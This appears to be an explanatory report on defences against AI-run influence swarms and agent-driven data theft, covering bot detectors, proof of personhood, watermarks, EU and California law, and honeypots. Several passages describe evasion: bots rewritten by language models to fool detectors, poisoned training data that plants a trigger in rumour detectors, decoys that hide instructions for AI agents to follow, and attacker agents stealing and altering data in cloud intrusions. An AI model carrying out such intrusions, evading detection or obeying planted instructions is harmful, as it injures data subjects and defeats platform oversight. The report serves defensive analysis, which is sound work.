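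Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once a campaign reworded its messages, staggered them or dropped the links. Comparing the meaning of messages worked better. It found loud campaigns, including some that spread one message in several languages, but missed quiet ones. It also raised more false alarms for some political perspectives than for others.

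Researchers usually have to use a platform's past suspensions as the correct labels, which favors detectors that find the kinds of campaigns platforms already catch. Planting the campaigns avoids this problem. But the channels in this study were in English and Russian, while much of Telegram's discussion of these conflicts is in Arabic, Hebrew and Persian, so the detectors may perform differently in those languages.

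Timing is still useful when combined with other evidence. In the Telegram data, about one forward in ten came within roughly two minutes of the original post, so fast copying is normal there. On 13 June 2025, the first day of the war between Israel and Iran, the channels posted ten times as many messages about the conflict as on a typical day that summer, because many unconnected channels were reacting to the same news. The LKM network's articles were more suspicious because supposedly independent sites published nearly identical text within three minutes.

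Shared infrastructure is harder to disguise with a language model than shared wording, because rewording a post does not change the device, internet address or phone number behind the account. Platforms can see much of this information, but outside researchers mostly cannot. Shared infrastructure can also mislead, since hundreds of students may use one university network, so it is most useful for confirming suspicions about accounts that already behave alike.

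Schroeder and colleagues suggest testing detectors against simulated swarms, because defenders cannot see how real ones make decisions. TeleTwin includes such a simulation, with agents imitating the real Telegram channels. Its daily activity had a correlation of 0.86 with the real data, compared with 0.64 for a simpler statistical model. But every detector failed in the simulation. The agents' ordinary messages were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones, so the planted campaigns did not stand out. A simulation can supply campaigns for testing detectors, but the results will mislead if its ordinary messages are less varied than real ones.

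### Detectors for single accounts

Bot detectors examine accounts one at a time. Researchers train them on accounts labelled as human or automated, so a detector can become outdated when the bots change. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) traces modern research to Cresci-2017, a dataset that grew out of work on Italy's 2014 mayoral elections. Existing detectors did much worse on bots that imitated human behaviour than on ordinary spam bots. Later datasets are larger, with 229,573 users in TwiBot-20 and almost a million labelled accounts in TwiBot-22, but most of their bots do not use language models.

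*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a detector for automated accounts that combines profile information, the rhythm of the account's activity and estimates of whether a model wrote its posts. To measure rhythm, it turns the account's history into a string of letters for original posts, reposts and replies, then compresses the string as a computer compresses a file. Repetitive activity produces a string that shrinks more than one from a person's irregular habits. The paper treats the estimates of AI authorship only as clues, because good models can produce text that such tools do not recognise.

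The detector was 98.46% accurate on one dataset of language-model accounts and 97.50% accurate on another, but each dataset has a weakness. One, BotSim-24, comes from a simulation. The other, Fox8-23, contains real bots that Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer discovered in 2023 because some of the accounts had accidentally posted messages revealing that they used a language model. Bots run by more careful operators would not appear in it. Its human accounts also come from older collections, some dating from 2017 to 2019. Because the detector uses details such as an account's creation date, it may partly have learned to tell old data from new.

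An accurate detector can still raise mostly false alarms, as can the misuse monitors that AI companies use. If agents run 1% of a platform's accounts and a detector correctly classifies 98.46% of agents and 98.46% of people, about six in ten of the accounts it flags will belong to people. A platform can use the detector's score to choose accounts for closer investigation, but should not suspend people on the score alone.

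*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts studies reporting detection accuracy above 98% with others reporting evasion rates of up to 29.6%. These figures come from papers on different problems. The accuracy figure is from a 2023 paper by Ghanem, Erbay and Bakour on recognising spam from its content. A spam filter can flag an advertisement for fake medicine without determining whether a model or a person wrote it.

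The second figure comes from *What Does the Bot Say?* (2024), in which Feng and colleagues used language models to make bot accounts look more human. This reduced the performance of existing detectors by up to 29.6%, which is not the share of bots that escaped. Together, the two figures support the conclusion that a detector's score can fall a lot when bots adapt to it, but they don't show the same detector doing well in the laboratory and badly on a real platform.

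An operator may also tamper with detectors' training data. Wei and colleagues describe attacks that plant a pattern in this data so that a rumour detector later fails whenever that pattern appears. Platforms therefore need to check both where their training examples came from and how well the finished detector performs.

### X's suspensions in 2026

X removed large numbers of fake and automated accounts in the months before the American midterm elections. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) describes a July campaign against accounts that used AI to reply to people automatically. Many of these may have been spam with no political purpose.

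In August, X announced that it had found a bot farm of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them had posted in ways that could manipulate debate over American AI and energy policy, according to *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026). That is one account in a thousand, so the total is a poor measure of the size of the campaign on that subject.

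On 14 October, X announced that it had suspended 13,000 accounts it linked to influence operations involving Iran, China and Russia. *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026) quotes X's statement that the networks had used fake accounts to post and amplify material about candidates and public figures "across the political spectrum". X did not give a figure for each country. It credited "proactive sweeps and investigations", a description that gives outsiders little to check.

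These totals show that X can remove accounts in bulk, but they don't measure how well it detects fake ones. To calculate precision and recall, researchers would need to know how many real people X suspended by mistake and how many fake accounts it missed. A large removal can also leave the most effective accounts in place. Six days after the October announcement, for example, one account spread the false video about James Talarico.

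### Proof that an account belongs to a person

Proof of personhood is meant to establish that a human is behind an account. A trusted organisation checks the person once, for example by examining an identity document or scanning their face or eyes, and issues a digital credential. With suitable cryptography, a platform can then confirm that the person holds a valid credential, and limit each person to one account, without learning anyone's name.

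The credential shows that a person obtained it, but not that the same person wrote a particular post. Its holder could let an agent use the account, sell access to it or lose it to a thief. Schroeder and colleagues suggest rechecking people periodically to limit hijacking. They also recommend passkeys, which replace passwords with a secret stored on the user's device. Passkeys make accounts harder to steal, but they don't prove that the user is human, because an operator can create one for a fake account.

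Adoption is still limited. World, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises and had verified more than ten million people by the end of 2025, a small number compared with the billions who use social media. EU law requires member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. These should let people prove a single fact, such as their age, without revealing everything on an identity card. This could make anonymous verification easier, though offering the wallets does not oblige platforms to use them that way.

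For anonymous speakers, the main danger is that someone could link their account to their identity check. A dissident may not trust the government that issued their identity document, or a company that could be ordered to hand over its records. Schroeder and colleagues warn that real-name rules could endanger activists and whistleblowers, and that millions of people online have no identification. They prefer systems that let verified people post anonymously. Such a system protects a dissident only if nobody, including the organisation that checked them, can connect the credential to the account.

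They also suggest a symbolic subscription fee. At $1 per account a month, the bot farm of 200,000 accounts would cost $200,000 a month, but the roughly 1,000 accounts of the Malaysian election platform would cost only $1,000. A fee would discourage huge, cheap botnets much more than a paid political campaign. It could also force an anonymous person to leave a payment record.

X tried a less intrusive measure in November 2025, when it began displaying the country where each account was based. The labels exposed some popular accounts that had posed as American but were run from abroad. A country label reveals much less than a name, but it can be wrong when someone uses a VPN. It may also give an agent the clue it needs to re-identify an exile who writes about a small community.

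### Identifiers for agents

Agents can also identify themselves by adding a cryptographic signature to each request they send to a website. The website checks the signature against a public key to learn which company or account is responsible. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests since 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, began work on a common format in 2025.

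Signatures are not yet a general way to trace agents, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. A signature also proves only that whoever controls the key sent the request. It can help a website trust a legitimate shopping agent or report one that has malfunctioned, but an operator who wants to impersonate a Bangladeshi voter will not sign the agent's requests. An unsigned request could come from a person, an old program or a malicious agent.

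Anonymous speakers who do not use agents lose nothing when honest agents identify themselves. But if websites start treating all unsigned traffic as suspicious, people will have to prove that they are human. People who rely on AI to write in a second language could also be disadvantaged if platforms give labelled accounts less visibility. Schroeder and colleagues accept that openly disclosed AI tools can help more people take part in public debate, so an agent label should not automatically count against the person using it.

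### Labels and watermarks on content

Content can carry information about its origin too. A provenance label is a signed record attached to a file. It can list the camera or program that created the file and any later edits. Companies including Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support Content Credentials, the best-known standard for these labels. A watermark is a pattern in the content, such as tiny changes to an image's pixels. To watermark text, a language model slightly favours certain words, and software that knows the pattern can test whether those words appear more often than they would by chance.

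Both methods can show that a particular tool produced a file, but not whether its message is true, since a genuine photograph can have a false caption and an AI-generated diagram can be accurate. Ordinary handling can also remove the evidence. For example, a screenshot does not keep the original file's label. Text watermarks are weakest in rewritten text and in short posts, which have too few words for a reliable test. A missing label or watermark therefore does not prove that a person made the content.

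Google reported in May 2025 that it had watermarked more than ten billion pieces of content, but an operator with an open-weight model can run it without a watermark. A watermark that identifies only the model poses little risk to anonymous speakers. A photograph's provenance record could be more dangerous if it includes the time, place or device, so a witness to police violence needs to be able to remove those details without making the picture look fake.

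The EU's AI Act makes some of this labelling mandatory. Developers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a form that computers can detect, and systems that talk to people must make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious. Organisations must disclose any deepfakes they publish. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

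The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market until February 2027 to add machine-readable marks. The duties will help most with ordinary companies and careless users. An operator who has already created a fake journalist is unlikely to add an honest label, though investigators may benefit if a commercial model has marked the material anyway. Under the editorial exception, an advertising agency with a named editor could also publish AI-written political articles without a label.

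### Audits, user warnings and money

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor activity continuously for unlikely patterns of coordination and to let outsiders audit the results publicly. The monitors would check how accounts behave and where they originate, not whether their posts are true, so platforms would not have to judge every political dispute. However, this approach would miss a lie told by one real person, and it could flag real people who act together to post something true.

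A useful audit would have to test for both missed campaigns and false alarms. Auditors could plant harmless test campaigns, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did in their data, and count how many the platform found. They would also need to report false alarms separately for different languages and political groups, because an acceptable average can hide a high rate in one group. Schroeder and colleagues add that companies should promptly disclose when they flag an account for coordination and give its owner a way to correct mistakes.

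The EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, pay for independent audits each year and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their global annual turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several violations, including restrictions on researchers' access to data and the misleading use of blue check marks, which anyone could buy and users might mistake for proof of identity.

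Enforcement also depends on national authorities, and a legal duty to reduce risks does little during a short campaign if nobody can enforce it before people vote. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reports that unfounded claims of electoral fraud made up a quarter of the disinformation that fact-checkers debunked around Spain's election on 29 November. Spain's coordinator for the Digital Services Act lacked the powers to press platforms to act. The Commission was also still due to update its election guidelines for platforms, with votes in France and Poland coming in 2027.

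Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" that would warn users when posts seem to come from a swarm, explain why, and let them hide those posts or see fewer of them. This could help the resident who cannot tell whether 100 complaints about her tap water are independent, but a mistaken warning could lead her to ignore 100 real neighbours. To protect privacy, the shields would calculate scores on the user's device. Because the device has access to only one person's feed, it would still need evidence from the platform about wider coordination.

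Users' feedback could also feed a shared early-warning system. Schroeder and colleagues recognise that swarms of fake accounts could attack it by vouching for their own propaganda and reporting real people who oppose them. The system would therefore need to check who was reporting before it counted the reports.

The proposed "AI Influence Observatory" would be a network of universities, civil-society groups and international bodies that collects evidence and publishes verified reports on incidents. The idea is sensible because evidence is now scattered among AI companies, platforms and journalists. OpenAI's tip about the marketer in Kenya shows that even informal sharing can help. But the observatory would add much less if companies shared only cases they had already decided to announce.

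Schroeder and colleagues also want to make manipulation less profitable. Platforms could refuse to pay for posts that swarms spread, ignore fake engagement when ranking content and calculating payments, and publish audited figures for bot traffic. Cutting payments would hurt spammers who depend on a platform's revenue sharing, but it would matter less to a propaganda firm whose client pays it directly. Audited figures might hurt that firm more, because its client could discover that the views it had bought were fake.

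### When governments control the defences

A system that detects coordinated deception can also flag protesters, who share links, repeat slogans and post at the same time, often from new accounts that do not use their real names. A government that can order platforms to act on those patterns could call the protest a swarm and have the accounts removed.

Schroeder and colleagues point out that domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information, so the people writing rules for platforms may have reasons to exempt themselves or target rivals. Badly designed rules could also let officials punish selected platforms, or discourage new kinds of social network that have no central owner. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest commercial penalties for platforms that do not comply, such as removing them from app stores or advertising markets. But someone still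 has to decide which platforms have failed to comply, and could abuse that power to silence an entire opposition network at once by having it removed from an app store.

Schroeder and colleagues propose using AI agents to answer manipulation with labelled counter-messages, which they call the most dangerous of their proposals. A ruling party could present its own propaganda as an official correction. The researchers would allow such agents only with independent oversight, public criteria for identifying a manipulative campaign and clear watermarks on every message. They would also limit the agents to verified cases of manipulation, so that the replies do not crowd out human voices.

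These safeguards depend on courts, auditors and journalists who can challenge the government, and many of the surveillance cases come from countries where those institutions are weak. Mali's interception platform already flags the use of encryption or a VPN as suspicious. A state that does this would probably use a swarm detector to look for its critics, regardless of the criteria. For people in such countries, user-controlled warnings and reports from an observatory abroad are safer than giving their own government new powers, though neither can force a platform to remove a fake account.

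## Protecting the data itself

An organisation that holds private data can decide how much to keep, who can reach it and how long a stolen password stays useful. These choices help whether the attacker uses a commercial model, an open-weight model or no AI at all.

### Interrupting a theft

Most of the useful measures are old. Two of them, least privilege and short-lived credentials, interrupt different stages of a theft. Least privilege means giving each account access only to what its work requires. Short-lived credentials are access keys and login tokens that stop working after minutes or hours.

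| Stage | Measure | Case where it might have helped | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | A second login step besides the password | 600 security devices with weak passwords | A stolen login token can skip both steps |
| Staying in | Short-lived credentials | Access keys left in the code of Android apps | A thief can sometimes renew them |
| Spreading | Least privilege | One supplier's systems opened the data of 200 customers | An administrator's account still opens a lot |
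| Collecting | Less stored data | Student applications, some from minors | Some old records have to be kept |
| Copying out | Limits and alerts on bulk export | 140,000 records taken through a search function | A patient thief can stay below the limit |

In 2024, the US agencies NSA and CISA recommended stronger logins and restricted privileges for cloud accounts. This advice still applies because, according to the Spanish data protection agency, AI makes known techniques faster, larger in scale and more adaptable without creating new threats (Vázquez Paredes, 2026, *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado*).

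### Why minutes matter

Agents can complete some stages of a theft before anyone reads an alert. TechNadu's *AI-Assisted Cloud Intrusion Compromises AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* describes a November 2025 attack in which an intruder used stolen credentials to gain full control of a cloud account in eight minutes.

Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an AI-run intrusion that made 56 requests in 141 milliseconds. A model could not have chosen them one at a time that quickly, so software probably sent them as a batch. But the whole intrusion lasted 16 days, so a security team that needed a day to react could still have cut it short.

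Suppose a thief needs three hours to copy a database at a steady rate. An automatic block after ten minutes limits the loss to about 6% of the data, whereas a person who responds after two hours loses two-thirds of it. The harm could be worse if an agent finds the most valuable records first. Automatic blocks will also sometimes lock out legitimate users, such as an accountant exporting a year's invoices.

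Limiting exports gives people more time to respond. At 1,000 records an hour, copying the 140,000 political records would have taken almost six days. But the limit has to apply to the whole search function, or a thief could divide the work among several accounts.

Short-lived credentials also work against slower thefts. If a credential lasts an hour, someone who steals it at a random moment has 30 minutes on average to use it. That could have interrupted the criminals who took three hours to control a company's cloud systems, but probably not the attacker who needed eight minutes. When an organisation revokes a stolen credential, it also has to cancel any means of renewing it and remove any new accounts the thief has created.

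EU law gives organisations 72 hours after discovering a breach to report it to their data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Reporting helps the authority and the victims respond, but many thefts will be over before the report is made.

### What decoy systems have caught

Honeypots are decoy computers that look valuable and vulnerable but do no real work. Defenders use them to watch how attackers behave, and some researchers have used them to look for AI agents.

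Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, hid instructions in the text their decoys showed visitors, such as a request to enter an unusual command. An ordinary script would not understand the request, and a person would need several seconds to read it and type a reply. The researchers' own agents usually replied within 1.7 seconds, so a visitor who followed the instructions that quickly was probably an agent.

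The decoys recorded 8,130,731 interactions in about three months, and eight showed signs of an AI agent. One of those eight may have been a person, because the visitor often took more than ten seconds between commands. By December 2025, the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions. Fourteen had passed the instruction test, and three of those had also passed the timing test.

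That is one confirmed agent in about 5.5 million interactions, but agents weren't necessarily that rare among attackers. A single internet address accounted for more than 156,000 of the interactions. The decoys also imitated only one kind of remote login, and an agent that ignored the hidden instructions would have looked like a script. AI companies increasingly train models to resist such instructions, so this method will probably miss more agents over time.

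In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoys that do not depend on tricking the agent. For example, an agent might have to write a record explaining a change to the system before it can get credentials. The record's wording gives clues about the model, and the way the agent handles slow commands gives clues about the scaffold.

In tests with their own agents, the researchers identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, compared with 7% for random guessing, and the right scaffold out of four 92% of the time, compared with 25%. The models' writing helped identify them even when they were told to give a false name. The method could tell a victim which AI company to contact, but it is less useful if the attacker's model is not among the candidates.

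*AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes an intruder on a decoy system run by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The decoy offered fake tools that appeared to supply cloud credentials and run commands. The intruder chose the credential tool within 348 milliseconds of receiving the tools' descriptions. It then took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes and tried five ways of copying data out.

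AWS concluded with "moderate confidence" that the intruder was an agent. A person would have needed longer to understand the tools, and a script would not normally be able to use them. But AWS acknowledged that a carefully written script could have been just as fast.

The AWS intruder's ability to use unfamiliar tools and change methods after a failure is better evidence of an agent than the intruder's speed. The intruder tested the stolen credentials within ten seconds, but so did a script described in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026). That script stole 53 decoy credentials over six days and tried to use them on a paid AI service.

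### Guarding AI keys

Attackers want AI keys partly because the keys let them run agents at someone else's expense. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers have taken over exposed AI services and used them to run agents against other organisations.

AI software can also hold credentials for other systems. *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target* (Sugue, 2026) reports that attackers tried to exploit known flaws in AI software on AWS's decoys about 680,000 times between January and March 2026. Faisal puts the third-quarter figure at 6.2 million. Both figures include attacks on AI software by any method, so attacks by agents may not have increased ninefold.

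An exposed server may be found quickly. Faisal reports that the median time for a new AWS decoy to receive an attack on AI software fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. In *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, Lenhard (2026) counted 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses to 14 decoy AI servers in four weeks. Most requests just checked what was available, and only about 6% of the addresses sent a request for a model to generate anything.

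Organisations can protect AI keys as they protect passwords to a production database, by keeping them out of code and public files. Using a separate key for each application makes unusual activity easier to spot and lets the owner cancel one key without stopping the other applications. A spending cap limits how much a thief can use a stolen key. A quick response would have helped the company whose stolen key criminals used for three weeks, even though nobody can revoke a key by hand within ten seconds.

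### The Spanish breach notification

Decoys hold no real personal data, so a break-in harms nobody. By contrast, Spain's first reported breach by an attacker's agent involved a real organisation. Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) describes the breach as deliberate misuse in its notice of 14 September 2026. A third party apparently used an agent to link several stages of an attack.

The agent ran on a well-known language model, but AEPD cautions that this does not mean anyone had compromised the model or its provider's systems, or had designed the tool for malicious work. Because the agent altered personal data, an organisation needs a record of changes and a clean backup to correct the data, in addition to limits on copying.

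### Information that is meant to be public

In 2023, data protection authorities from 12 jurisdictions issued a joint statement on scraping, the automated collection of information from websites. They said social media companies have to protect public profiles too. Their suggestions included limiting how many profiles an account can view in an hour or a day and watching for new accounts that search for other users unusually quickly.

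These limits work better against mass collection than against a search for one person. At 500 profiles a day, one account would need 200 days to copy 100,000 profiles. An agent investigating one person can open a few pages on each of many sites, much as a curious reader would. Sites also can't rely on visitors to identify themselves truthfully. The script that stole the decoy credentials was disguised as web crawlers from several AI companies.

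Limits on scraping make it harder for researchers and journalists to investigate disinformation. Antonakaki and Ioannidis needed more than a million public Telegram messages to test their detectors of coordinated campaigns. X ended researchers' free access to its data in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists used to track how stories spread.

Archives also lose material. In August 2025, Reddit said it would block the Internet Archive, a non-profit that preserves web pages, from saving most of Reddit's site because AI companies had taken Reddit data from the archive. EU law gives approved researchers access to data from the largest platforms, but a freelance journalist or a small archive may not qualify.

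Some changes protect people with less loss of useful information. A newspaper can remove hidden location data from a photograph before publishing it and keep the original in case someone needs to verify the location. Publishers can also make records harder to link. Since 2018, the EU's Court of Justice has used initials for private individuals in many of its published rulings. Lawyers can still follow the reasoning, but a journalist will find it harder to tell whether the same person appears in several cases.

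Interviews and forum posts need more care because the details that make them useful can also reveal who wrote or said them. Before releasing a set of interviews, researchers could check whether an agent can identify the participants. Li reported a cost of 50 cents or less per attempt, so testing all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews once would have cost at most $625. Later models might still identify participants that the test missed, and nobody can recall every copy of a published file.

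An archive can give approved researchers access to sensitive interviews under a contract or in a secure room. This protects participants better than publishing a redacted file, but it slows honest researchers and makes their work harder for outsiders to check.

### The law on public and inferred data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data remains protected after it becomes public. An organisation that collects it still needs a lawful reason and usually has to tell the people concerned. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions. One exception covers sensitive facts that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. A candidate's party membership would normally qualify, but a leaked membership list would not.

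The strict rules can also apply to inferences. In 2022, the Court of Justice ruled that they covered publishing the name of an official's partner, because the name could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case, the court added that the rules apply even if the information is incorrect. By the same reasoning, a company that uses AI to label someone a government opponent is handling sensitive data even if the label is wrong.

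California's privacy law excludes information from government records and information that people have made public themselves. But the state's attorney general said in 2022 that a business's inferences about a person can count as personal information even when they come from these exempt sources. If a business inferred from public web pages that a babysitter is alone in a certain house on Thursdays, the law could therefore protect that inference even though it doesn't protect the pages.

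These laws would not reach many of the people described here. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal activities, so a stalker's private file may not be covered, though stalking is a crime in many countries. Nor does it apply to national security work. Enforcement can be difficult even against an identifiable company. In 2024, the Dutch authority fined Clearview AI, an American company, €30.5 million for building a face-recognition database from public photographs. Clearview said the decision was unenforceable.

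### Deleting what others already hold

People in the EU can ask organisations to erase their personal data. If an organisation has published the data, it may also have to take reasonable steps to tell others using the data about the request. Exceptions protect journalism, research and archives. Erasure can make a person harder to profile, as Chen and colleagues found when publishers removed pages about some of the study's volunteers. But erasure requests can't remove data from stolen databases on criminals' computers, and removing a fact from a trained model is much harder than deleting a page.

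Data brokers make the problem worse because hundreds of companies may hold the same person's details. California's Delete Act lets residents send one deletion request to every registered broker through a state system called DROP. It opened in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August. They must check for new requests at least every 45 days and have about 90 days in total to act and report the result, so the deadline for the earliest requests passed around the end of October.

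Brokers also have to keep deleting any new data they obtain about the same person. The fine is $200 per request for each day a broker fails to comply, so ignoring 1,000 requests for 30 days could cost $6 million. It is too early to know how well brokers are complying, because the law does not require independent audits until 2028.

DROP does not remove data that a company collected directly from its own customers. It also does not remove exempt information that came from public records, so a people-search site may still be able to publish a home address that it found in a property register. People in danger need protection before their address enters those records. California's Safe at Home programme gives eligible residents, including victims of stalking, a substitute address to use with government agencies.
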